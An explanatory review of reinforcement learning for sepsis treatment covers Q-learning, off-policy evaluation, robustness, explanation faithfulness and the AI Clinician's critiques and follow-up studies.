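# Transparency and robustness limits of reinforcement learning in clinical diagnosis and treatment

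## How treatment policies are learned from patient records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An algorithm works through many recorded or simulated sequences, each with a numerical score for how it turned out, and learns which decision to take at each point to maximize the total score. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the available information about a patient to the next action, such as a test, a question, a drug or a dose. Many medical problems involve such sequences, since a dose at noon changes the patient's condition at four o'clock, and the result of the whole course may stay unclear for days. Researchers have learned policies for HIV drugs, epilepsy and mechanical ventilation, and sepsis has become a recurring test case. Because of how these policies are learned, they are often hard to explain, and their advice can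 change with a small difference in a measurement, in how the training records were prepared or in the hospital that uses the policy.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. It can lead to shock, multiple organ failure and death. Doctors treat the accompanying low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and sometimes vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, as WHO's *Sepsis* (2024) describes. Fluids can restore circulation but may build up in the tissues and harm the organs, and vasopressors also carry risks. Clinicians differ widely in how they manage these treatments, which is one reason to search patient records for a better rule for using them.

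### From a hospital stay to a decision process

Researchers usually model treatment as a Markov decision process. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) built a typical one from the records of 19,275 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, an intensive-care research database.

The state is the summary of the patient's data that the policy uses to choose a treatment. Gottesman and colleagues used 47 features, including vital signs and laboratory results, each summarised over four-hour intervals, a step called binning. The action is the treatment for the next interval. They sorted fluid doses into five levels, one for no fluid and four for the quartiles of the doses physicians had given. They did the same for vasopressors, which gave 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions. The transition model is the probability p(s′ |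 s, a) that a patient in state s who receives action a will be in state s′ four hours later. Nobody knows these probabilities for sepsis, and the records contain only samples from them.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, as defined in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026). A patient's current measurements may not satisfy this assumption. Two people with the same blood pressure this afternoon may respond differently to another litre of fluid if one of them has already had six. Designers therefore put some history into the state. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) includes the total fluid so far and the highest vasopressor exposure among its 20 variables. Using the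 entire history as the state would make the assumption true by construction, but the history is usually too large to learn from.

The reward is the number that the algorithm tries to maximise. Two sepsis studies, by Pei, Bo and colleagues and by Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020, *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*), set it to zero at every step except the last, when survival earns +100 and death −100. Survival is a clear goal and easy to measure, but it provides feedback only once, at the end. Rewarding an earlier target, such as blood pressure, would give quicker feedback, but Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that a reward for blood pressure alone could teach a policy to overdose patients with vasopressors.

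A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, survival at the end of a stay of 13 intervals is worth 100 × 0.99¹², or about 89, at the first decision. With γ = 0.95, it is worth about 54. By a common rule of thumb, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is roughly 17 days for γ = 0.99 and little more than three days for γ = 0.95. Tang and colleagues chose 0.99 so that late deaths would count nearly as much as early ones.

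These pieces combine in the Q-value, the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | first state s, first action a ]

Without discounting, a Q-value of 60 on the ±100 scale corresponds to an 80% chance of survival, because 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

### Q-learning

With correct Q-values in hand, choosing a treatment is easy: take the action with the highest one. Q-learning, the classic method for finding them, starts from arbitrary values and corrects them one recorded step at a time:

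Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value: the reward that followed, plus the discounted value of the best action in the patient's next state. The bracket is the difference between this estimate and the old one, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate. Suppose a moderate fluid dose has a Q-value of 40, α is 0.1, γ is 0.99, and the best action in the patient's next state has a Q-value of 60. There is no reward yet, so the new estimate is 0.99 × 60 = 59.4, and the Q-value rises by a tenth of the difference, to 41.94. At the last step of a stay there is no next state, so the new estimate is +100 or −100. Over many passes through the records, the outcome at discharge comes to affect the Q-values of the earliest decisions. Tang and colleagues replayed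 randomly drawn patient stays a million times before their estimates settled.

When the states are a few hundred patient groups, the Q-values fit in a table. When the state is a list of continuous measurements, a neural network usually replaces the table, and the dose it outputs depends on thousands of numerical weights. Gottesman and colleagues noted in 2018 that it is usually hard to tell which features of the data led to a particular suggestion from such a policy.

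### Learning without experiments

Reinforcement learning had its best-known successes in games and simulators, where an algorithm can try actions and learn from the results. Some low-risk health tools also learn this way, such as phone apps that vary their prompts to encourage walking and learn from the response. An algorithm cannot experiment like this on intensive-care patients, so a policy for vasopressors normally comes from offline reinforcement learning, which uses only existing records.

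A patient's record shows only the outcome of the treatment that patient received. The Q-learning update nevertheless takes a maximum over all actions, including ones that clinicians rarely chose in that state. The Q-values of these rare actions are guesses, and the maximum selects those that are too high. Gottesman and colleagues saw this in their own policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Without records of untreated patients who were as ill, the algorithm rated minimal treatment above aggressive treatment.

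Several remedies keep a policy close to what clinicians did in the patient records. Tang and colleagues allowed an action in a state only if clinicians had taken it there at least five times. Pei and colleagues used a language model trained to imitate clinicians to propose eight candidate doses. A separate numerical model then picked the dose with the best estimated value, favoring doses on which its two internal estimates agreed. They acknowledge that a proposed dose may still have little support in the data.

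Confounding is a different problem, and more records of the same kind do not solve it. It arises when something, such as severity of illness, affects both the treatment and the outcome. Sicker patients get more vasopressors and die more often, so an analysis that misses part of their severity will attribute some of their deaths to the drug. Suppose a doctor raises the dose because the patient's skin looks mottled, but the database has no field for skin. The estimated Q-value of the higher dose will then be too low because it reflects the poor prognosis that the mottling indicated. No statistical test can establish that the records contain every such factor, so researchers have to judge whether this is plausible from clinical knowledge. The problem compounds over a sequence of decisions, since each treatment responds to the effects of earlier ones. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder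 for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that cautious offline algorithms limit extrapolation but cannot correct a confounded comparison. Researchers can still examine how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a result. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) applied bounds based on this idea to policies for fluids and vasopressors in MIMIC-III.

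### Estimating how a policy would perform

Before anyone follows a learned policy, its developers need some idea of how patients would fare under it. Off-policy evaluation tries to work this out from the care that other people gave. Importance sampling does so by reweighting recorded patients according to how closely their care matched the learned policy. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the learned policy picks action a in state s, and μ(a | s) for the probability that clinicians did. The weight of a patient's record is the product of the ratios over all steps t:

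w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

The estimated value of the policy is the average of w × R over all patients, where R is the total reward in the record.

The product makes the estimate unreliable. If a policy recommends exactly one action in each state, and clinicians chose that action with probability 0.2 at each of ten steps, a record matches the policy throughout with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 9.8 million. A matching record has a weight of 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, and a record with any mismatch has a weight of zero. With unlimited data, the large weight would offset the rarity of matches, and the estimate would be right on average. But the test set of Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients. With these probabilities, it would almost certainly contain no match, and the estimate would be zero. If one survivor did match, the estimate would jump to about 253,000 on a scale that ends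 at 100.

Real stays vary in length and clinicians are more predictable than that, so the actual count was slightly higher. On average, 25 of the 3,855 patients had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 intervals, compared with 13 in the data as a whole, so the evaluation depended on a few patients with unusually short stays. Even a policy that always copied the clinicians' most common choice matched only 167 patients. In one comparison, this selection made a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appear to beat every other policy, because the only patients who matched it were those who had not needed treatment.

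Two adjustments are common. Weighted importance sampling divides each weight by the average weight, which keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes but introduces some bias. Softening gives every action that the policy rejects a small probability, so that a mismatch no longer reduces the record's weight to zero. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a usual choice of 99% for the recommended action and 1% spread over the rest. With a similar rule, Tang and colleagues could count 2,801 of 4,189 test stays as usable. That count overstates how much the stays contribute to the estimate. With 25 actions, each rejected action gets a probability of 0.01/24. If clinicians were equally likely to choose either action, a single disagreement would shrink a record's weight nearly 2,400-fold compared with agreement, so most of the usable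 stays may still contribute almost nothing.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the weights. It holds the policy fixed and trains a separate model to predict the future reward under it, with a target much like the one in Q-learning:

r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

The method uses the policy's own next choice in place of the best available one. The estimate is the average predicted value over the patients' first states after many rounds of fitting. It can use far more of the data because no stay has to match the policy from beginning to end. However, it is only as good as the model's predictions for treatments that clinicians rarely gave.

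Tang and Wiens compared the methods on a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate the true value of each policy. They trained 96 policies with different settings and checked how well each method ranked them. Fitted Q-evaluation had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true values and weighted importance sampling 0.74, while the learning algorithm's own value estimates stayed below 0.3. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise reports that fitted Q-evaluation did surprisingly well in a comparison of 33 methods. However, the simulator was an easier test than hospital data would be, because its default training data came from a clinician policy that chose treatments at random. Every option therefore had ample coverage, and treatment did not depend on severity.

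On real records, estimates that rely on a model can be far too high. Gottesman and colleagues also valued their policy with a fitted model of how patients change and obtained figures of up to 70, although the value would have been only about 50 if every patient had survived after a stay of average length. Pei and colleagues estimated that their policy beat the clinicians by 0.214 on a scale from −1 to +1, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Ignoring discounting, that means about 11 more survivors per 100 patients, in a test group where 15 in 100 died. It is hard to believe that different doses of fluids and vasopressors would prevent most of those deaths. Fitted Q-evaluation agreed with their main estimator, which combines importance weights with a model, but this offers limited reassurance because both depend on the same recorded state and so on the same assumption about confounding.

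### Three kinds of robustness

When researchers call a treatment policy robust, they may have any of three properties in mind, and each needs its own test.

Robustness to input perturbation describes how stable a trained policy's output is when one input value changes slightly for the same patient. The change may come from a measurement error, rounding or a late laboratory result. If someone makes the change deliberately to alter the output, it is an adversarial perturbation. The test for robustness is to change the input and run the same policy again.

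A policy is robust to design choices if its advice stays similar when developers retrain it on the same records with different choices. These choices include the length of the intervals, the reward, the grouping of patients, and even the random starting point. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups with a standard clustering algorithm, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times, changing only the random start of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups instead of 100, agreement fell to 14%. Even if each policy were steady under small changes to a patient's data, the patient's treatment would still depend on which policy the hospital installed.

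Distribution shift is a difference between the data a policy learned from and the data it is used on. Gottesman and colleagues caution in their 2019 guidelines that a policy may fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment have changed. Zhao adds that a policy can cause a shift itself, a problem prediction models mostly avoid. Changing treatment also changes which states patients reach, and can lead them to states with few records. Testing robustness to these shifts requires data from other places and later periods, and ultimately monitored use.

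Stability alone is no virtue. A policy that recommends no treatment for anyone would pass the first two tests without a flaw.

### When two doses nearly tie

How much a sudden change of advice matters depends on the Q-values behind it. In an invented example, a policy is choosing between a low and a high dose of vasopressor for a patient whose lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, measures 2.0 millimoles per litre.

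| Lactate (mmol/L) | Q-value, low dose | Q-value, high dose | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61.0 | 60.9 | Low |
| 2.2 | 60.2 | 60.3 | High |

A lactate difference of 0.2, which could be laboratory error, switches the dose. If both Q-values are accurate, the switch is harmless because the two doses differ by only 0.1 on the ±100 scale, or about one survivor in 2,000 patients. But if the high dose's true value for this patient is 40, and the estimate of 60.3 is an artefact of sparse or confounded records, the same change in lactate lowers the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, with no difference in the output to reveal the error.

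Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, study the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. When the gap is small, a small error in the Q-values can make the wrong action rank first. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that this mistake loses little value when the true gap is small, and that a larger gap makes it worse but less likely. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) places the danger between these cases, where the true gap is about as large as the error. It also shows that bias can spread from state to state through the updates and make even a much worse action look best. Hospital records are prone to this kind of error because confounding pushes the estimates in a consistent direction.

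Near-ties between treatments are common in sepsis. Tang and colleagues built a policy that returns every action close to the best one, and with a margin of 5%, it returned more than one action in half of the states. Showing clinicians all of these options is more honest than switching between them, and it leaves room for considerations that a survival reward omits, such as side effects. But errors in the Q-values carry over to the sets of actions. In some states, the highest doses were rated nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that intensive treatment and no treatment led to similar results. Confounding by severity would produce the same pattern, and the two explanations cannot be distinguished using the Q-values.

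### What an explanation has to contain

A model that predicts a patient's risk of death makes one prediction from one set of measurements, so an explanation can simply identify the measurements that raised the predicted risk. Tools such as SHAP and LIME do this by scoring how much each input contributed to the output. They can also be applied to a policy, one state at a time, but *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the causes of a sequential decision can lie in the past or the future as well as in the current inputs. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes SHAP and LIME as limited for that reason.

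For the invented patient, the explanation "lactate is 2.2" correctly identifies the input that led the policy to choose the high dose over the low one, but it omits the low dose and the difference between their scores. A doctor will feel freer to use her own judgement if she learns that the low dose scored 60.2 against 60.3 than if she learns that it scored 20. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) calls explanations that include the rejected alternative contrastive, because they explain why the policy did not choose another action.

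The explanation must also state which later actions the policy assumed. Each Q-value describes the expected result of giving one dose now and then following the policy at every later step. Bellemare and colleagues point out that even the Q-value of an inferior action is based on making that mistake once and then returning to the best course. If the night team plans to wean the patient off vasopressors whatever the software recommends, neither Q-value, 60.2 or 60.3, describes this patient's prospects.

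Outcomes are also delayed, so a Q-value of 60 compresses days of illness into one number. A clinician can check that number only if someone breaks it down into the outcomes it summarizes. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) proposed answering questions about an action by describing the expected consequences of taking it and then following the policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) defines these consequences precisely, as the expected value of a chosen outcome a given number of steps after the action. For a vasopressor dose, that could be the chance that blood pressure has recovered after 8 hours, or that the kidneys are failing after 48, alongside the same figures for the rejected dose.

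An interpretable policy has a decision rule that a clinician can read and follow directly, such as a short list of thresholds for blood pressure and lactate. The rule shows exactly how the dose was chosen, but not what outcome to expect from it. Any other policy needs a separate explanation, whose quality depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually determined the output. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which takes the distinction between faithful and merely plausible explanations from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg, warns that a language model may answer a clinical question correctly while citing concepts that had no influence on its answer. Pei and colleagues use a language model to write a rationale only after the other components of their system have fixed the dose, so the rationale cannot influence the treatment. They do not present it as an account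 of how the dose was chosen.

A faithful explanation is useful largely because it can reveal a policy's bad reasons. If sparse records have inflated the Q-value of leaving the sickest patients untreated, a faithful explanation will show that the policy is based on an estimate that these patients do better without treatment, and an intensive-care doctor will see the error at once. A fluent but unfaithful explanation, such as a paragraph about the dangers of fluid overload, would hide the error.

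## The AI Clinician for sepsis

Much of the work on learned sepsis treatment builds on the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, described a policy that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor every four hours. They reported that its choices were, on average, reliably better than human clinicians'. Other teams soon reused the system's data and code, so its design has influenced many later policies.

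### Building the policy

The training records came from MIMIC-III and covered 17,083 intensive-care admissions for sepsis at one Boston teaching hospital. The team described each patient by 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment already received. They averaged or summed these over four-hour intervals, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They set aside a fifth of the admissions to compare candidate models.

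The researchers grouped the intervals into states using k-means clustering. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They used 750 centres, which produced 750 states, each containing intervals with similar measurements. Two more states represented survival and death. The 25 actions combined five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with a discount factor of 0.99.

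For each state and action, the team counted how often patients had moved to each of the other states and converted the counts into transition probabilities. They left out actions that clinicians had rarely taken in a state, using a cut-off of five occurrences. The data were still thin. The 13,666 training admissions averaged about 14 intervals each, or roughly 197,000 in total. That left about ten intervals per pair of state and action from which to estimate the probabilities of moving to any of 752 states.

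Once the transition table is fixed, a method called policy iteration can find the best policy for it exactly. It starts with a random policy π and calculates the value of each state under that policy:

V(s) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, π(s)) [ R(s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here R(s′) is the reward for reaching state s′. The method then assigns each state the action with the highest value, recalculates the values, and stops when no change brings an improvement. The resulting policy is optimal for the table, but its effect on patients depends on how well the table describes them.

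### Evidence from the second database

The team built 500 models from different random selections of the records. They scored each policy by weighted importance sampling on the admissions they had set aside, and kept the one with the highest 95% lower confidence bound. They then tested it on a second database, eRI, with 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive care units. The policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. It favoured less fluid and more vasopressor. Patients in eRI received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

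A value of 84.5 is implausibly high. A survivor's reward of +100 is worth about 88 after discounting over a 14-interval stay. If stays in eRI were about that long, the estimate implies that about 98% of patients would have survived, although 16.4% actually died in hospital. The comparison with clinicians also depended on how the algorithm had grouped the patients. When the team kept the chosen policy fixed and modelled the clinicians' behaviour with 500 different clusterings, the policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

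The paper's other main evidence is that mortality in eRI was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, and rose as the doses departed from the advice in either direction. This comparison does not rely on importance sampling, but confounding can produce the same pattern even if the dose has no effect, so the pattern does not prove that the advice was right.

Suppose 800 patients have mild sepsis. The policy advises no vasopressor for any of them, their doctors give none, and 40 die. Another 200 are severely ill. The policy advises a medium dose for them, their doctors give anything from none to a very high dose, and 80 die, with the same death rate at every dose. Nearly all the patients whose doses matched the advice are then mild cases, and their mortality is close to 5%. Those who received much more or much less than the policy advised are all severe cases, and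 their mortality is 40%. Unrecorded differences in severity can produce the same pattern within a single state. Palmer (2019) likewise found it hard to tell whether the finding in favour of less fluid was causal or only an association.

### A readable table without reasons

The finished policy is a table with one recommended action for each of 750 states. It is easier to inspect than a neural network because anyone with the code and the data can look up the row for a patient's state, see the recommended doses and count the past cases they are based on.

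Each state in the AI Clinician's table groups patients whose values on some four dozen measurements are close to the same average. The states lack the clinical names a doctor would expect, such as "early shock with failing kidneys", and two patients may share a state for different medical reasons. The only explanation available from the table for a dose is that it has the highest Q-value, which depends on estimated transitions through hundreds of other states.

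Komorowski and colleagues tried to explain the policy's recommendations using random forests, which combine many decision trees to make predictions. One forest predicted from a patient's measurements whether clinicians would give a drug, and another predicted whether the policy would recommend it. The team then ranked the measurements by their importance to each prediction, found that the policy relied mainly on sensible ones, and called its decisions clinically interpretable. Such a ranking describes the policy's behaviour across all patients, so a doctor cannot use it to learn why a particular patient should get a vasopressor at a given moment.

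### The critique of February 2019 and the reply

In the original paper, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the clinicians' actual treatment in most of the 500 models. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) attributed this partly to importance sampling. If a patient dies after receiving treatment that differs from the policy's choice, the record gets almost no weight in the policy's score, so the death lowers the clinicians' score but barely affects the policy's.

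The original team replied in March with a technical note, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the no-drug policy's score was uninformative because it reflected only the healthiest patients, but denied that their own policy's score had the same flaw. They argued that a bias toward healthy patients would have led their policy to recommend mostly no treatment, whereas it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

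This reply confuses learning with evaluation. Policy iteration derived the doses from the transition table, and the team used importance weights only to choose among the 500 candidates and score the winner. The doses are therefore weak evidence of whether the score is sound. Jeter and colleagues make the reverse mistake when they suggest that importance sampling taught the policy to withhold treatment from the sickest patients. Their objection to the score still holds despite this mistake.

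Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system from its published description, because they did not yet have the code. They used one-hour intervals and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment for long periods when mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg, the usual treatment target. The note's reply is convincing, because the rebuilt policy was a different model trained on a different group of patients, and one selected case proves little. The patient's own doctors had also tolerated a pressure of about 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours while barely increasing the vasopressor, which suggests that they relied on information missing from the record.

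The four-hour intervals were a more serious problem. Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to the drug and return to normal within one interval. The interval's summary may then show a normal pressure alongside a vasopressor dose, and the algorithm may learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was "quite coarse", describing it as an initial compromise with the available data, and that the policy could have learned some incorrect decisions. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) reports a related timing error in most sepsis studies of this kind.

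The two sides also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to include short-term goals such as blood pressure. The note cites randomised trials in which different blood-pressure targets made no difference to mortality, and others in which treatments that improved short-term measurements led to worse survival. These results are a good reason to reward survival. Blood pressure was already among the variables that defined the states, so the policy could take it into account unless the four-hour summaries hid the drug's effect.

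The note fully answers one objection about the second database. Jeter and colleagues had calculated an implausibly high sepsis rate of 83.5%, and the note shows that adding 901,383 patients without signs of sepsis to the denominator lowers it to about 10.4%. It also defends the exclusion of hospitals that did not reliably record drug infusions.

The note was less successful with the curves relating mortality to dose. In MIMIC-III, patients who received 1.2 litres less fluid than advised had almost double the mortality, while in eRI the same shortfall made no visible difference. The note cited the small MIMIC-III test set and uncertainty about how much fluid patients need. It also disclosed that the curves averaged each patient's differences, so a litre too much followed by a litre too little counted as perfect agreement, and it presented new curves based on absolute differences. Jeter and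 colleagues had also pointed out that patients who received more fluid than the policy advised may already have been sicker. The note did not answer this objection, and using absolute differences does not solve the problem.

The AI Clinician's developers conceded that their ranking of measurements "does not provide interpretability at the level of an individual patient". They also stressed that the system was a proof of concept, far from ready for clinical use, and that they had limited it to treatments that clinicians chose relatively often. By their own figures, however, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in only 513 of the 750 states. In the other states, nearly a third of the total, clinicians had chosen it less often or never.

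Jeter and colleagues had also asked for evidence that the transition table fitted the data. A simulation of 2.5 million hospital courses under the clinicians' policy predicted 22.47% mortality, against 22.5% in the records, and an average course of 14.51 intervals, against 14.42. These averages matched closely despite an underlying fault.

### One patient's simulated recovery

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, found the fault by looking at individual patients. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code, using 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III, and searched for states in which its advice was rare and far more aggressive than normal care. For patients in those states, they simulated what the model predicted would happen if doctors followed the advice. The simulation takes the recommended action, draws the next state from the transition table, and repeats until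 the patient survives or dies, or 20 intervals pass. A clinician can then compare the simulated course with the patient's real medical notes.

One of these patients was a woman admitted to intensive care after coronary bypass surgery. About eight hours into her stay, doctors started fluids and vasopressors. By 20 hours they had stopped or sharply reduced them, and she was recovering without complications. She came off the ventilator within the first day, and doctors gave her diuretics to remove excess fluid. She went home in good condition five days after the operation.

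At 20 hours, her measurements were mostly normal apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. The training data contained 632 intervals in the same state.

| | Most common action by clinicians | Action recommended by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid over four hours | 30 ml | 848 ml |
| Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | 0 | 0.13 |
| Times clinicians chose it | 161 | 6 |
| Patients who survived | 148 | 6 |
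| Patients who died | 13 | 0 |

The policy would have restarted both treatments in a patient who no longer needed them. Chest images had already shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and another 848 ml could have made that worse. The last two rows of the table suggest why the model rated the action so highly. All six patients who had received it survived, compared with 92% of those who received the common treatment. But if the action also carried a 92% chance of survival, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time, and the model did not account for the small number of cases.

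Ji and colleagues simulated five courses for the woman, none of which resembled a real recovery. In two, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors. In most, she was still on the drugs at discharge, although doctors normally wean patients off them and watch for a relapse first. Her simulated blood pressure barely changed after the dose, whereas her real pressure had risen promptly when doctors gave her the drug earlier in her stay. A doctor who saw only the recommended dose might have thought it reflected an insight the doctor lacked. The simulated courses show that the dose's estimated value was based on an unrealistic recovery.

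Ji and colleagues then looked for the same faults across the whole dataset. Among stays that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% of those in the training data ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 52.8% of the simulated ones. The four-hour intervals may explain part of this. The model recorded the highest dose in each interval, so a patient who received a vasopressor briefly and then stabilised would appear to have left still on it.

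Another cause was how the original code handled long stays. It cut each record off after 20 intervals and then added an immediate transition to survival or death, even if the patient was still in intensive care. The transition table does not track elapsed time, so these artificial endings raised the estimated chance that a stay would end at any point, including its first few hours, and the simulations produced too many short stays. The average length can still be correct if other simulated stays are long, so the check in the 2019 note could miss the problem.

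The woman's case was chosen because it was extreme, but the policy preferred rare and aggressive treatments in many other states too. In the 100 states where clinicians had chosen the policy's action least often, that action appeared in the data an average of 6.4 times per state. The usual treatment in 99 of these states included no vasopressor. The policy recommended one in 87 of them, and a large dose in 49. Together, the 100 states made up about a quarter of the training data.

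Ji and colleagues also examined the case of a man who died of lung cancer and pneumonia. In all five simulations, the model predicted that he would survive with only restrained use of fluids and vasopressors, although no dose of either could have treated his tumour.

### Bedside studies

The AI Clinician was later used in research on how doctors respond to advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) based an interface for clinicians on it, and *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used its dose suggestions in a prescribing experiment with 24 patient scenarios. Aldo Faisal, one of the system's original developers, also worked with colleagues on a hazard analysis of it. A simulation study observed how doctors responded to safe and unsafe advice on sepsis treatment.

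Imperial College London, where the system's lead developers worked, also planned to test it in British hospitals. The first study, XP1, received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the system in "shadow mode" in two National Health Service trusts, with its recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty. According to the later registration for a second study, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, XP1 presented batches of patient data to off-duty intensive-care doctors to check the algorithm's safety.

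XP2 was to put the system on bedside computers in four intensive care units and enrol 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. Doctors would say whether each suggested dose seemed appropriate, whether it would change their prescription, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it automatically. The study was meant to test whether the system could run reliably on a working ward, in preparation for a large randomised trial. It had no comparison group, so it could not have shown whether the advice helped patients.

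XP2 was registered to start in February 2023 and finish that June. In June 2026, AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), a copy of the registry entry, still listed the study's status as unknown and the last update as February 2023. No results from XP1 or XP2 appear to have been published, and there is no sign that the randomised trial has begun.

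## Sepsis policies retrained with different design choices

The AI Clinician's developers built 500 models from the same database and kept only the one with the best score. If the other 499 would have recommended substantially different doses, the chosen model's advice depends partly on choices the developers could reasonably have made differently, not just on the patients in the records. Researchers have tested for this by changing one such choice, retraining the policy and comparing its advice with the original's.

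### Clusters and treatment options

In the 2018 test by Gottesman and colleagues, restarting the clustering left only 26% (± 5 points) of treatment choices unchanged, and doubling the number of clusters left 14% (± 2 points) unchanged. Two policies that picked at random from the 25 actions would agree 4% of the time, so the records constrained the advice only loosely. The percentages appear to count only exact matches. If so, they treat a change between adjacent fluid levels the same as a change from no fluid to the maximum, and don't measure how much of the difference would matter to a patient.

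In another experiment, the team kept the same 750 clusters and varied only which patients were in the training set. They split the records at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and estimating its value on the rest. Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of ±100. Weighted estimators gave more realistic values but led to different conclusions. A doubly robust estimator, which combines importance weights with a model of future rewards, put the learned policy above the clinicians' value of about 30. An estimator that used only the weights showed no clear advantage. The favourable result deserves less trust because the fitted model's overestimates carry over into it.

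Besides the policy that under-treated the sickest patients because it lacked untreated cases to learn from, Gottesman and colleagues described one that intubated patients (put them on a ventilator through a tube in the windpipe) noticeably more often than doctors did. The policy could only decide when to intubate, a restriction that seemed a harmless way to simplify the problem. The algorithm had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment available to it. When the team added fluids and vasopressors to the list of actions, the excess intubations disappeared.

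### A deep network with one setting changed at a time

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) reports a broader test of a deep Q-network, which computes Q-values with a neural network. The test used data from the first 72 hours of intensive care for 7,956 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. The baseline policy made a decision every hour and received a reward whenever the patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days fell. It summarised the patient's history with an LSTM, a network that reads a record step by step and updates its summary as it goes. The researchers then varied one setting at a time. For each setting, they trained five policies with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights, and kept the policy with the highest estimated value.

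One alternative replaced the LSTM with a GRU, a similar network that performs about as well on many tasks. Another omitted past fluid and vasopressor doses from the patient's history. The table gives the share of hourly decisions in each category and the average estimated value over the five seeds.

| Policy | No vasopressor | Top vasopressor level | No fluid | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
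| Clinicians | 84% | 4% | 60% | – |
| LSTM, past doses included | 40% | 16% | 68% | 2.9 |
| GRU, past doses included | 23% | 17% | 61% | 3.6 |
| LSTM, past doses left out | 0% | 13% | under 0.1% | 3.7 |
| GRU, past doses left out | 1% | 60% | 0% | 9.8 |

Leaving out past doses had the largest effect. The average recommended dose rose 1.6 to 1.8 times for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 times for fluid. Lu and colleagues argue convincingly that, without the earlier doses in the state, the algorithm attributes bad outcomes to a low current dose. Both treatments do cumulative harm, so doctors hold back when a patient has already had a lot, and such patients tend to do badly while receiving little treatment. All three earlier deep Q-network studies of sepsis that the team reviewed left out past doses.

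The GRU policy without past doses gave the top dose level of both drugs most of the time, yet it had the highest estimated value. A developer who chose a policy by estimated value would therefore have chosen the most dangerous one in the table. The values may not be strictly comparable, because each setting probably had its own model of mortality risk.

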